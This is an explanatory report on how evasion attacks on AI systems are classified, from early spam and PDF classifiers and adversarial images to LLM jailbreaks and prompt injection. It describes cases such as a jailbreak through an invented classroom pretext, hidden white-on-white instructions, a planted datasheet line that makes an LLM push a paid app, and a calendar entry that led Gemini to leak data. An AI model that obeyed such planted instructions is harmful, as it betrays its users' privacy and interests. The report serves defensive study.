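# How evasion attacks on AI systems are classified: mechanism, visibility to humans, entry point, attacked component and attacker position

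## What an evasion attack is and how one is described

An evasion attack uses a crafted input, such as an email, image, document or request, to make a trained AI system give a wrong or forbidden result without changing the underlying model. For example, a spammer might choose words that a spam filter rates as harmless, or someone might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera software reads it as a speed limit sign. On a wide reading of the term, a user who talks a chatbot into writing something its operator has prohibited is also carrying out an evasion attack.

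These attacks work because AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Training adjusts a program's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit the examples. The trained system usually behaves well on inputs like those examples but can fail badly on an input built to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that much of cryptography rests on. Developers adopt many defences because these appear to work in practice, and a new attack technique may defeat them.

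In November 2025, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. LLMs are large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. According to *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025), the guide is mainly for developers and IT managers who operate a model that another company has trained. Most of them will never retrain the model, but they can change the system around it, and to do that sensibly they need to know what kind of attack they face.

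### The decision boundary

Suppose a spam filter counts how many words each email shares with known advertising and how many it shares with the recipient's ordinary mail. Each email can then be plotted as a point on a graph, with one count on each axis. Training draws a line, called the decision boundary, between spam and legitimate mail. Real classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) may use thousands of measurements or more, so the boundary is a surface nobody can picture, but it still separates one category from another.

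The line is estimated from examples and does not run exactly where a careful human would draw it. An evader looks for a way to alter a spam message so that it falls on the legitimate side of the line, even though any person would still call it spam. The altered message is called an adversarial example. The OWASP AI Exchange, a software-security foundation's guide to AI, describes an attacker who adds a word to a phishing email. The pitch to the victim is unchanged, but the detector no longer flags the email. OWASP's *Input threats* explains that small changes suit attackers because they take less work and because people and automated checks are less likely to notice them.

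### Poisoning and backdoors

Evasion attacks happen after training, whereas poisoning attacks happen during it, when the attacker tampers with part of the training data, its labels, the weights or the training code. The damage from poisoning remains in the finished model. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) distinguishes crafted inputs that shift a model's output from weaknesses implanted in the model.

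Backdoor attacks don't fit neatly into either category. An attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a particular pattern in the corner of an image, and later presents an input that contains it. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing may well miss the fault. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

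OWASP classifies the second half of a backdoor attack, in which someone shows the model the trigger, as an evasion attack called "evasion after poisoning". Like other evasion attacks, it feeds a deployed model an input made to produce a wrong result. But the attacker also planted the weakness, which changes the defence. An ordinary attacker who knows nothing of the model's insides may need thousands of queries to find an input that works, so limiting queries slows the attack. OWASP calculates that 10,000 attempts at one per minute would take about a week. A backdoor attacker has a working input from the start, so OWASP doesn't count query limits as a useful control here. The defender has to ask where the model and its training data came from. If evasion is defined as an attack that leaves the model unchanged, backdoor attacks are excluded.

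Many AI systems search a collection of documents while they answer, and an attacker may add a doctored text to that collection. This is an evasion attack because it doesn't change the model's weights, although people often call it "poisoning" the database. Deleting the text leaves the model as sound as it was before the attack, whereas deleting a poisoned training file after training has no effect until someone retrains the model.

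Besides evasion and poisoning, BSI lists a third family, privacy attacks, which extract information about the model, its training data or its users. Privacy attacks are named after the attacker's goal, so they can overlap with evasion. In an earlier guide to generative AI models, BSI (2024) mentions attackers who use evasion to breach privacy by planting instructions in outside content to obtain someone's chat history.

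### The parts of a system

Few organisations today let outside users reach a model directly. When a company uses an assistant to answer customers' emails, for example, each message first goes through a preprocessor, ordinary software that converts raw input into a form the model can take. It strips formatting, extracts text from attached images, and splits the text into tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model operates on. The message may then go to a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests before they reach the main model and often checks the main model's answers too.

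The main model then receives the customer's message together with the operator's standing instructions and any documents the system retrieves because they seem relevant, such as a returns policy or the customer's earlier letters. The main model may also have tools, which let its output start a web search, run a command or send an email. A system that acts through tools is an agent. At the end, a human reviewer may have to approve refunds above a certain sum.

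Any of these parts can fail, and they do not all receive the same input. The reviewer sees a page on a screen, while the model gets the underlying text, which can include characters that, as BSI notes, a program processes but a reader never sees. OWASP also warns that reviewers who must approve a long run of mostly harmless actions soon stop paying attention.

### Three uses of one word

Security bodies disagree about which attacks count as evasion. BSI uses the broadest definition. Its 2024 guide includes small changes to a text, such as misspellings and look-alike characters, as well as two attacks that work through the text's meaning, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to do something its safety training or rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in the model's input to override its task. The injection is indirect if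 the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a web page. According to Paganini, BSI's November 2025 guide defines evasion equally broadly.

The first version of BSI's 2024 guide used the term "adversarial attacks", which BSI changed to "evasion attacks" to follow NIST. However, in NIST's March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" only for predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to things. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they list direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection instead. They also note that people use generative models for predictive tasks, which blurs the division. One of BSI's examples is a generative language model that screens social media for hate speech. An attacker gets past it by altering a few characters, a method spammers have long used.

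OWASP instead distinguishes evasion, which feeds a model misleading data, from prompt injection, which feeds it manipulative instructions. It treats jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompt injection. The distinction is useful in practice because the defences differ. A developer can counter misleading data by training the model on adversarial examples labelled with the correct answers, or by slightly distorting every input so that finely tuned manipulations stop working. OWASP's main emphasis for manipulative instructions is on limiting the damage through narrow permissions and human approval, because OWASP considers prompt injection hard to prevent and, under current designs, impossible to solve within the model alone.

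Data and instructions are hard to tell apart in a language model's input because the model receives everything as one stream. OWASP makes the same point about agents, where user data and system commands "share the same context plane". Some of OWASP's own examples are also hard to classify. Under prompt injection, it cites an automated search for small changes to a prompt that get round a model's safety training, which is an old evasion method applied to a chatbot. It also describes a harmless-looking product photo whose pixels an attacker has tuned until the model behaves as if told to be abusive. The photo is hard to class as either data or an instruction, because it contains no readable text but affects the model as an instruction would.

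From here on, this report uses "evasion attack" in BSI's wide sense. The main advantage is that a single attack needs only one name. For example, an email may have to get past a guard model by crossing its decision boundary and then deliver instructions to the main model, which the narrower uses would count as two kinds of attack. The drawback is that the term alone no longer points to a remedy, because it covers both attacks countered by adversarial training and attacks countered by narrow permissions. A classifier's good record against "evasion" in the older literature is therefore no evidence of how a chatbot will handle planted instructions. Whether something counts as an evasion attack in the wide sense can also depend on an operator's or developer's rules. A misread stop sign is an error by any standard, but a chatbot's answer is forbidden only if the operator or developer has forbidden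 it.

### Why one label is not enough

Even a narrower label such as "jailbreak" covers attacks that call for different defences. In one of BSI's examples, a chatbot refuses to write a news article claiming that science has shown cats to be dogs, but writes it after the user explains that he teaches English and needs an invented article for a translation exercise. This attack calls for better training of the main model or a check on its answers. Another user might put a forbidden request into an encoding that the filter does not recognise but the main model can still read, which calls for a preprocessor that decodes text before it reaches the filter. A third might begin with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden subject over ten turns. For this attack, OWASP advises tracking the whole conversation, since checking each message separately may find nothing wrong.

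Success rates have the same defect. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports 3,312 test cases on three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using single prompts and no access to the models' internals. The attacks succeeded 22.6 percent of the time on a yes-or-no count, but a four-level scale that also counts partial leaks of forbidden information showed that this figure understates the weakness. Newer models have since replaced these three, so the figure is dated. Even when it was new, it was of little use to an operator because it didn't show whether a filter missed the request or the main model should have refused it. The paper proposes sorting results by the checkpoint that failed.

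The right response to an attack also depends on who the attacker is. A jailbreaker is the system's own user, and BSI suggests temporarily blocking users whose content the filters repeatedly stop. In an indirect prompt injection, however, the user is usually the victim. Blocking the calendar's owner would have punished the wrong person when Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, a case described in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

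### Five axes

A more useful description answers several questions separately, as BSI's 2025 guide does. *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime-prevention congress, names the parameters. Five of them serve as axes, and each axis is a single question with a set of possible answers.

| Axis | Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How does the crafted input cause the failure? | An invented classroom exercise gives the model a reason to set a rule aside |
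| Visibility | Would a human looking at the input see the manipulation and recognise it as one? | No: the text is white on a white background |
| Entry point | Through which channel does the input reach the system? | A web page that the system summarises |
| Attacked component | Which part of the system is the input made to mislead? | The guard model that checks requests |
| Attacker position | Where does the attacker stand in relation to the system? | Outside it, as the author of a document it retrieves |

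BSI calls the second parameter the presence and type of obfuscation. Visibility to humans differs slightly from this, because attackers can disguise something from a filter as well as from a person, and because people overlook things that nobody has disguised. BSI's 2024 guide gives an example of such an oversight. The developer of a paid gaming app uploads a 20-page datasheet to a gaming forum's database. Most readers stop after the short description at the beginning, so they miss a plainly printed sentence in the middle that instructs any language model to praise the app and its price. When some teenagers ask an LLM to search the forum for a new game, it recommends the app over free alternatives.

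In another of BSI's examples, a web page carries an instruction in white letters on a white background, with the aim of collecting email addresses. Like the datasheet attack, it uses a direct instruction, arrives in content that the system reads, targets the main model and comes from an outside author. The two cases differ only in visibility, but this changes which defences work. BSI recommends stripping invisible text from inputs, which would remove the white letters but not the instruction in the datasheet. It also suggests enclosing outside content in special markers so that the model can better tell it from the user's instructions, which applies to both cases.

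BSI also lists the attack objective as a parameter. Attacks on classifiers are usually divided into untargeted ones, which seek any wrong answer (a cat classified as anything other than a cat), and targeted ones, which seek a particular wrong answer (a panda classified as a gibbon). OWASP notes that this distinction disappears for a yes-or-no classifier such as a spam filter, because each input has only one possible wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues sort objectives by the kind of harm: loss of availability, loss of integrity (the system does its job wrongly), loss of privacy and, for generative systems, misuse. Knowing the objective helps a defender judge how much is at stake, but is less useful for deciding where to intervene, because attackers can use the same route for very different ends. For example, an instruction planted in a web page might make an AI assistant run resource-intensive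 queries that slow the whole system down or, if the assistant has access to a mailbox, send the user's chat history to a stranger.

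## Mechanism and attacker knowledge in attacks on classifiers, 2004 to 2018

Email spam was an early test of whether learned classifiers could cope with opponents who react to them. Simple filters called naive Bayes classifiers did well at first, but spammers then learned to add innocent words to their messages and break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest as a game in which the spammer and the filter each have costs and rewards.

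A naive Bayes filter gives every word a score, which is positive if the word is more common in spam than in ordinary mail and negative if it is rarer. The filter adds up the scores for a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. The spammer loses one point for each added word and gains 20 for each delivered spam, so adding more than 20 words is not worthwhile. The best strategy is to add the words with the lowest scores first, until the total falls below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words.

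Their remedy was a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy. For each message, it considers which spams the spammer could have turned into that message and how likely those spams are. This filter missed only 93 of the altered spams and blocked no legitimate mail. The improvement was smaller when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. In that case, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

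These results depend on the spammer behaving as the filter expects, and on each side knowing the other's costs. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never reached a stable state. The filter soon treated the innocent words that the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and the filter then began to treat them as innocent again.

### Influence, violation and specificity

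*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a classification for attacks on learning systems in general. Its main example was an intrusion detection system, which labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion.

The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the system or analyse it offline without altering training. The second axis, the type of violation, separates integrity attacks, which make the system label intrusions as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. The third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim to get any intrusion through.

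In this scheme, poisoning is causative, and evasion in the narrow sense is exploratory and violates integrity. A spammer who must deliver one particular advertisement is near the targeted end of the scale. "Targeted" here means that the attacker has a particular input in mind, whereas in research on images it means that the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

Barreno and colleagues matched defences to classes of attack, though they called this work speculative. Against causative attacks they suggested regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training and so leaves less for an attacker to exploit with doctored examples. Against exploratory attacks they suggested hiding information about the classifier, but they doubted how much this would achieve. An attacker usually knows something about the problem and can learn a little more from each "request denied" response. If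 the attacker also knows which learning algorithm the defender used, a few well-chosen probes may be enough. They therefore treated the algorithm as public, as security engineers normally do.

The three axes do not cover how the attacker found an input that works. A spammer who guesses at innocent words and one who has stolen the filter's word scores both carry out exploratory integrity attacks. The spammer with the scores will need fewer attempts, so limiting attempts would mainly hinder the one who guesses.

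### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted in 2017) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Security researchers call such a description a threat model.

Biggio and colleagues define the attacker's goal as an input that the classifier rates as harmless with high confidence. An input that only just crosses the decision boundary would also get through, but the defender could stop it by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker's knowledge may include the training data, the features (the measurements the classifier uses), the type of algorithm, the trained weights, and the classifier's responses to chosen inputs. The attacker's capability is what they can change and by how much. In a PDF file, for example, removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one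 is easy. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed their simulated attacker only to add objects, up to a fixed number.

Biggio and colleagues tested PDF classifiers on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, which they repeatedly split into halves for training and testing. The classifiers received each file as counts of about 100 keywords that mark the objects inside a PDF. The researchers set each classifier to raise a false alarm on 0.5 percent of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added more keywords. Designers can compare classifiers this way, since a more secure one gets worse more gradually.

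A linear classifier multiplies each keyword count by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always got past this kind of classifier by adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords. The attack was simple because the weights are the same for every file, so the attacker could keep adding whichever keyword counted most towards "harmless" and move to the next when that keyword reached its limit.

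In a second scenario, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the weights or the training data. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the real classifier had been trained on, and used them to train a substitute classifier, called a surrogate. Attacks built on the surrogate worked on the real classifier only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. In the main experiment, the attacker labelled the 100 files with the real classifier's outputs. Using the files' true labels gave similar results, so an attacker who already had correctly labelled files could have prepared the attack without querying the real classifier.

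The neural networks in the study at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because the attack was weak. Its search followed the slope of the networks' scores, which were almost flat over large regions, so it stopped before making progress. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known harmless ones, which allowed the search to continue. Five years later, other researchers also mistook weak attacks for strong models, on a larger scale.

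Until then, many researchers had hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Šrndić and Laskov had assumed this about PDF detectors. They later used the method of Biggio and colleagues to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

Researchers now usually describe attacker knowledge in three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as the features and the type of algorithm, and a black-box attacker sees only the model's responses. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) applies the white-box and grey-box levels to attacks on PDF detectors and classifies the perfect-knowledge scenario as white-box.

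### Adversarial examples in images

In the same year as the PDF study, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that image classifiers could fail on changes too small for people to notice. They looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes a classifier *f* return a chosen wrong label *l*:

minimise the size of *r*, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

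with every pixel kept within its valid range. They found a barely visible change of this kind for every network and every image they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1.

Random noise was much less effective than changes tuned to fool the classifier. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51 percent correctly classified, while tuned changes about one-sixteenth as strong left none. A developer who tests a model by adding random noise will therefore learn very little about its resistance to attack.

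Many later attacks turn the problem round. They fix the largest permitted change, ε, and look for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

Here *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Attackers may not confine themselves to such small changes, but the limit gives researchers something definite to measure.

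Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs little more than multiplication. Take a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs whose weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each input by 0.05. The best plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. The score then shifts by

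0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5

If the score started at −2, which the usual conversion turns into a 12 percent probability, it ends at 3, or 95 percent, even though no single input has moved by more than 0.05. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and, if every weight had size 0.1, would typically shift the score by only about 0.16. The tuned change shifts the score more when there are more inputs. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same average size, the shift would be 50, which helps explain why images, with their many pixels, are so easy to attack.

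Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are designed to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. If so, a single gradient calculation should be enough to attack them. In their fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the error changes with each pixel, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, the method made one neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent, although people could still read the digits easily. On a photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, changed a larger network's answer.

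Evidence from 2019 counts against the linear explanation as an account of neural networks, although *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had described it as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave between a normal image and its adversarial counterpart. If the explanation were right, both images should lie in one region where the network is linear, but they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The arithmetic still holds for linear classifiers, and the fast gradient method still works on networks. But developers should be wary of choosing a network as safer because it is "less linear".

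### Gradients, queries and transfer

An attacker can find a working input in several ways, which call for different amounts of knowledge.

| Mechanism | What the attacker does | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Calculates which changes raise the model's error most | The model's structure and weights (white-box) |
| Query attack | Submits variants and compares the responses | Responses only (black-box), though knowing the features helps |
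| Transfer attack | Finds a working input on another model and submits it to the target | Similar data or a similar model, but not the target's weights |

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how well an attacker can evade a classifier using only queries. They considered the assumption of perfect knowledge in Dalvi and colleagues' game unrealistic. Their attacker knows the features, has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can ask for a verdict on any other. If the attacker changes the blocked message step by step into the accepted one, the verdict must change at some step, which reveals a feature that affects it. For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find an evading message whose changes are as close to the minimum as desired, with a number of queries that stays manageable as the number of features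 grows. For features that are either present or absent, the attacker can find a message that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one, without reconstructing the whole filter.

How much each response reveals also matters. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates attackers who know the whole model from those who see a numerical score and those who see only a verdict of malicious or harmless. An attacker who sees a score can tell whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same, while one who sees only the verdict learns nothing until the input crosses the decision boundary. Withholding confidence scores is therefore a simple and sensible defence against query attacks where users need only the verdict. It will not stop a patient attacker, because Lowd and Meek's methods use only verdicts. It combines well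 with limits on the number of queries and with the kind of monitoring Barreno and colleagues proposed, which looks for a sudden cluster of inputs near the boundary.

None of this hinders a transfer attack, in which the attacker searches for adversarial inputs on a different model. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one network often fooled others with a different structure, and even networks trained on separate data. Among their digit classifiers, the share of one model's adversarial images that another model misclassified ranged from 2 to 87 percent. A low rate is workable only if the attacker has many images to try and does not have to succeed on the first attempt.

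Transfer is the main reason secrecy is a weak defence. Keeping the weights secret prevents a direct gradient attack on the target, but the attacker can still calculate gradients on a surrogate model. To prevent that, the defender would have to hide all data resembling the training data. The defender of a spam filter cannot do this, since anyone can collect spam. Secrecy may be more useful for a system with few installations, where Barreno and colleagues thought hiding the features could be realistic.

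### Diffuse changes and patches

The image attacks described so far make a tiny change to every pixel. Another kind changes a small area by any amount and leaves the rest alone. Researchers call the altered area an adversarial patch.

The linear example shows why both can work. Changing all 1,000 inputs by 0.05 shifts the score by 5. If the attacker instead changes 50 inputs by 1.0 each, and their weights also have an average size of 0.1, the shift is 50 × 0.1 × 1.0, again 5. An attacker who can choose where to put the patch may shift the score further by covering the inputs with the largest weights.

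Attackers can find both patches and diffuse changes through gradients, queries or transfer, so patches need no separate grade of knowledge. The two differ in what the attacker must control. A diffuse change usually requires control over the whole digital image, and may stop working after the image is compressed or captured by a camera. A patch can be a printed object placed in front of a camera, but the attacker must then design it to work at many angles and distances.

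The difference matters to defenders because a model that resists one kind of change may be vulnerable to the other. For example, a guarantee that a model withstands tiny changes to every pixel does not cover stickers.

### Adversarial training and smoothing

If the attacker searches for the input with the largest error, the defender can run the same search during training. This is adversarial training. At each step, the developer generates adversarial examples for the current model and trains it to label them correctly. As a formula, the developer looks for the weights θ that

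minimise the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) over all permitted δ ]

The attacker solves the inner part by finding changes to the input that increase the model's loss, and the developer solves the outer part by training the model to reduce that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method for the inner part, and the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86 percent or more. The 17.9 percent figure probably understates the error rate under stronger attacks, because the model was tested against the same one-step attack used in training.

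Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran a stricter test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacking nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The strongest on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was a form of adversarial training that uses many small gradient steps to find each adversarial example. A network trained this way classified 47 percent of the images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 8 of 256 brightness levels. An undefended network classified 95 percent of unaltered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues added that such training was hard to carry out on large image collections and gave only limited protection against kinds of change that the developer had not trained for.

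Randomised smoothing gives a provable guarantee of robustness. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can change the labels of only a few. If one label is far more common than the others, the defender can calculate a distance within which no change to the input could alter the result. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a label given to 99 percent of the copies, that distance is about 0.58, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The change in the linear example, 0.05 on each of 1,000 inputs, measures about 1.58, well outside the guaranteed distance.

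These figures are dated, but the general picture had not changed by 2025. In that year's NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues named adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's outputs) as the defences that had held up. All three reduced accuracy or required more computing time, and making a model that resists evasion and stays accurate remained an open problem.

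### Why hiding gradients failed

Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined relied mainly on depriving the attacker of useful gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Some of these defences passed the image through a processing step that has no gradient. Others made random changes, so that the gradient differed each time, or ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Standard attacks use the gradient to find adversarial examples, so they failed and the models looked robust. But removing the gradient does not move the decision boundary. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with another method can still find them.

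Athalye and colleagues found other ways around defences. If a cleaning step returns an image almost identical to the one it received, the attacker can ignore that step when estimating the gradient. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them. Randomness that only scrambles the gradient therefore fails as a defence, while smoothing succeeds because it uses the votes to prove that no nearby adversarial example exists.

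A tester can look for signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. A white-box attacker has every option that a black-box attacker has, so if black-box attacks work better, something is blocking the white-box search. A one-step attack should not work better than one that takes many steps, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not catch every case, but researchers began to use them as a test for defences to pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that the five signs cannot settle whether a defence hides its gradients, particularly if it injects random noise. To find out whether a defence works, a developer needs to test it with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

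### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Most of this research concerns attackers who can compute the gradients of the target's model, and some critics doubt that such attackers exist outside universities. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. In 100 suspicious cases, they found simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. The attackers had relied on their knowledge of phishing.

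*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicised "real-world" attacks and raises a similar doubt. Some of the attacks would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Others were carried out by academics without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attempt them. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. Outsiders cannot see the model's weights or query the model freely, and the features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot adjust them at will. The paper concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in this field.

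This is a good argument about where to spend money, but worst-case tests are still needed. An attacker doesn't need a deployed model's gradients to carry out a transfer attack, as the test with a surrogate trained on 100 PDF files showed. The difficulty of adjusting the features is a more serious objection, but it varies by application. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but it may be hard to alter network traffic without breaking the intrusion.

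Simple tricks and gradient attacks are also more alike than the slogan implies. A linear filter's gradient is its list of weights, so a spammer who pads a message with well-chosen innocent words is guessing at what a gradient attack calculates. Defenders can use that calculation to find out how much damage such guesses could do, which they can't learn by testing only against the tricks seen so far. Dalvi and colleagues' ordinary filter missed about a fifth of the spam in the mail it had been facing, and nobody could have told from that figure that a few added words would let all of it through. Biggio and colleagues argued on these grounds for looking for weaknesses before attackers do. An operator with a small budget should still deal with stretched logos and padded emails first, but a developer who claims that a classifier resists evasion has to show how it performs against the strongest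 attack available.

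## Visibility to human reviewers, 2018 to 2026

Image researchers usually limited how far an attack could change each pixel, and many justified the limit by saying that people would not notice a smaller change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked who those people were. They counted well over fifty recent papers on defences that used such a limit. These papers only occasionally mentioned a real system that someone might attack this way, and almost never discussed one at length. Goodfellow, who helped write the critique, had originally intended the limit to define a toy problem that would be easy to score. He had hoped that solutions to it would carry over to more realistic attacks, but the best ones did not seem to.

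### Five sets of rules for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit. Some attackers must start from a particular input and alter it, while others can build an input from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes too slight for a person to tell it from the original | No convincing example |
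| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that leave its content intact | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A banned visitor wears a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or still does its job | A spam email must contain the advertisement, and malware must run |
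| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition |

Only an attacker in the top row needs invisibility, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product, service or system that would put an attacker in that position. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, side with the pirate and will tolerate obvious cropping. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a cruder one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

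The pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel changes most pixels a good deal, yet hardly anyone will see the difference. Researchers keep using such formulas because asking people whether they notice each change is slow and, according to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), too expensive. The paper adds that good formulas are harder to find for text than for images.

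Gilmer and colleagues took the best pixel-limit defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within that limit, and tested it against attacks that did not have to obey the limit. In the first test, they altered only the background of each image, by large amounts, and left the digit legible. The defended model got every image wrong. In the second test, they drew a line across each image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed about six tries to produce an error.

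### When a person is watching

The face-recognition example also shows when invisibility does matter. A visitor can wear anything that fools the camera if nobody is watching the entrance, but needs a disguise that passes for an ordinary face if guards are there. Similarly, a driver who gets a traffic camera to misread a number plate gains little if a clerk then looks at the photograph.

Gilmer and colleagues took cases like the number plate as evidence that attackers would prefer other methods, such as a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well. That is reasonable for a driver who only wants to avoid a fine, but less convincing when the attacker needs a person to approve a refund, a post or an agent's next action. A clerk would refuse an unreadable refund request, so the attacker wants one that looks ordinary to the clerk but has a different effect on the model. Hiding an attack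 from people is therefore worth the effort mainly in systems that require human approval.

When a person does look at a crafted input, there are three possibilities, and they call for different remedies.

A reviewer may be unable to perceive the manipulation at all, as with white letters on a white page. Reviewers then need a different display or tool, because being more careful won't help.

A person may notice an attack and think it harmless. Gilmer and colleagues discuss attacks on voice assistants, for which researchers had made sounds that people could not understand but devices took for commands. Someone in the room would hear a burst of noise and might well ignore it. Training people can help with attacks like this, and so can giving them more time, since they notice more when they can look for longer and have a reason to search.

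Finally, the person may recognise an attack straight away. Such attacks still succeed when nobody looks or someone looks too late. For example, a moderator may remove an obviously offensive video a day after it went up, when it has already reached an audience.

### What people and filters can each read

Human reviewers often work alongside an automated filter, and the two can fail on different inputs. The table below sorts attacks by whether the reviewer and the filter can each read the harmful content, in the sense of having access to its meaning. A filter that can read an attack may still fail to flag it.

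| | The filter can read it | The filter cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| A human can read it | A plainly worded advertisement or forbidden request | An insult in which look-alike characters replace some of the letters |
| A human cannot read it | An instruction in white letters on a white page, which software extracts along with the rest of the text | An instruction that the page does not display and that is also in an encoding the filter does not recognise |

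Spammers and abusive posters need people to read what they write, so they disguise it only from the software. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tested this kind of disguise by replacing characters in text with similar-looking ones. The accuracy of the language models of the time dropped substantially on several tasks, while people were affected only mildly or not at all. Recipients can complain about such messages, which gives the defender some help.

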